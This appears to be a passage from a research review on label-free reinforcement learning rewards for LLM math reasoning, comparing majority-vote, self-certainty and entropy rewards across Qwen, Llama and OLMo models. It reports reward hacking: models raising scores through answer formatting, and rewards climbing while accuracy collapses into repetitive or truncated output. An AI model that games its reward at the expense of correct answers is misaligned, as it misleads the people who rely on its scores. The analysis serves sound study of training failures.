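In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. For most base models, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. They also counted correct answers and correctly formatted responses separately for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. Over the first 20 steps, correctly formatted responses rose from 429 to 492, while correct answers went from 291 to 289. The benchmark score had improved because the model put more of its answers in the format the grader required.

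By step 40, the model gave fewer right answers. The paper reports 235, but the categories in the same table add up to 261, so one of the figures must be wrong. Words that signal a change of direction or a reason, such as "wait", "but" and "because", also became rarer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model had stopped reconsidering its first idea.

He, Zuo and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this pattern in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with five rewards, including agreement with the majority answer. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as reference answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about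 1,000 steps.

With the majority reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$, a fully optimised round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the four-sequence example, the answer shared by ba and bb starts at 60%. At $\beta = 1$ it reaches 80% after one round and 92% after two, and eventually the other answer disappears, even if it is the correct one. Rewarding sequence probability would instead favour ab. The choice of reward therefore determines which of the model's preferences training strengthens, but none of these rewards depends on whether the preferred answer is correct.

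He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Still, training on six problems where the best-rewarded solution was usually wrong corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. Two test problems are very few, but the result fits Li and colleagues' explanation that training on some problems affects others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

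The way a model fails depends on what the reward leaves out.

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | Slow loss of accuracy while agreement rises |
| Self-certainty, updated with the model | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty from a frozen copy | The model appends a second, already solved problem |
| Total probability or total log-probability | Very short solutions |
| Average log-probability or negative entropy | Long or repetitive text |

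Most of these failures are length problems that also occur in beam search. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an entropy reward led Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat a single character regardless of the prompt, while Intuitor remained stable over two passes through the training problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues saw a decline using Intuitor's reward, the same 7,500 problems and similar settings, so the method appears to be sensitive to details. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate to prevent the 7-billion-parameter model from collapsing.

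Rising confidence is not a useful warning sign, because the training rewards it. Falling entropy is ambiguous, since it also accompanies the early gains. Sudden changes in solution length are easier to spot, and pass@N can reveal a loss of variety while pass@1 is still improving, as with Qwen3-8B-Base under SePT. But measuring pass@N and choosing the best checkpoint both require reference answers, so a method that trains without labels may still need some to decide when to stop.

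He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoids collapse because the model changes less on other problems. They recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a particular test set rather than for large training runs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by changing the reward. It compares solutions to the same problem at several ranked levels of token certainty, turns the comparisons into yes-or-no rewards, and uses those rewards selectively. The paper reports better results than earlier confidence rewards.

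### Do the gains carry over from Qwen?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows the largest gains in several of these studies, but it is a poor choice for testing whether a reward works. *Sharpen Without Search* points out that this model improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness. Not every Qwen model does, and random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' control experiment.

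Other model families also improve, but usually by less. On MATH500, Intuitor added 4 points for a Llama model and 7 for OLMo, close to what GRPO achieved with reference answers. Distilling the power distribution added 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its default sampling settings, which is about one standard error. SePT made the same Llama model slightly worse. Llama-3.2-3B-Base stayed near zero on MATH after Intuitor training, probably because it could not yet follow the chat format.

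A model's previous training may matter as much as its family. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models benefited little. To test why, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of at least 0.49 improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below barely changed. They conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But mixing in the instruction-tuned model also makes the base model better at formatting its answers, which would remove the easiest improvement to gain from training, so the experiment can't show whether entropy or formatting explains the result.
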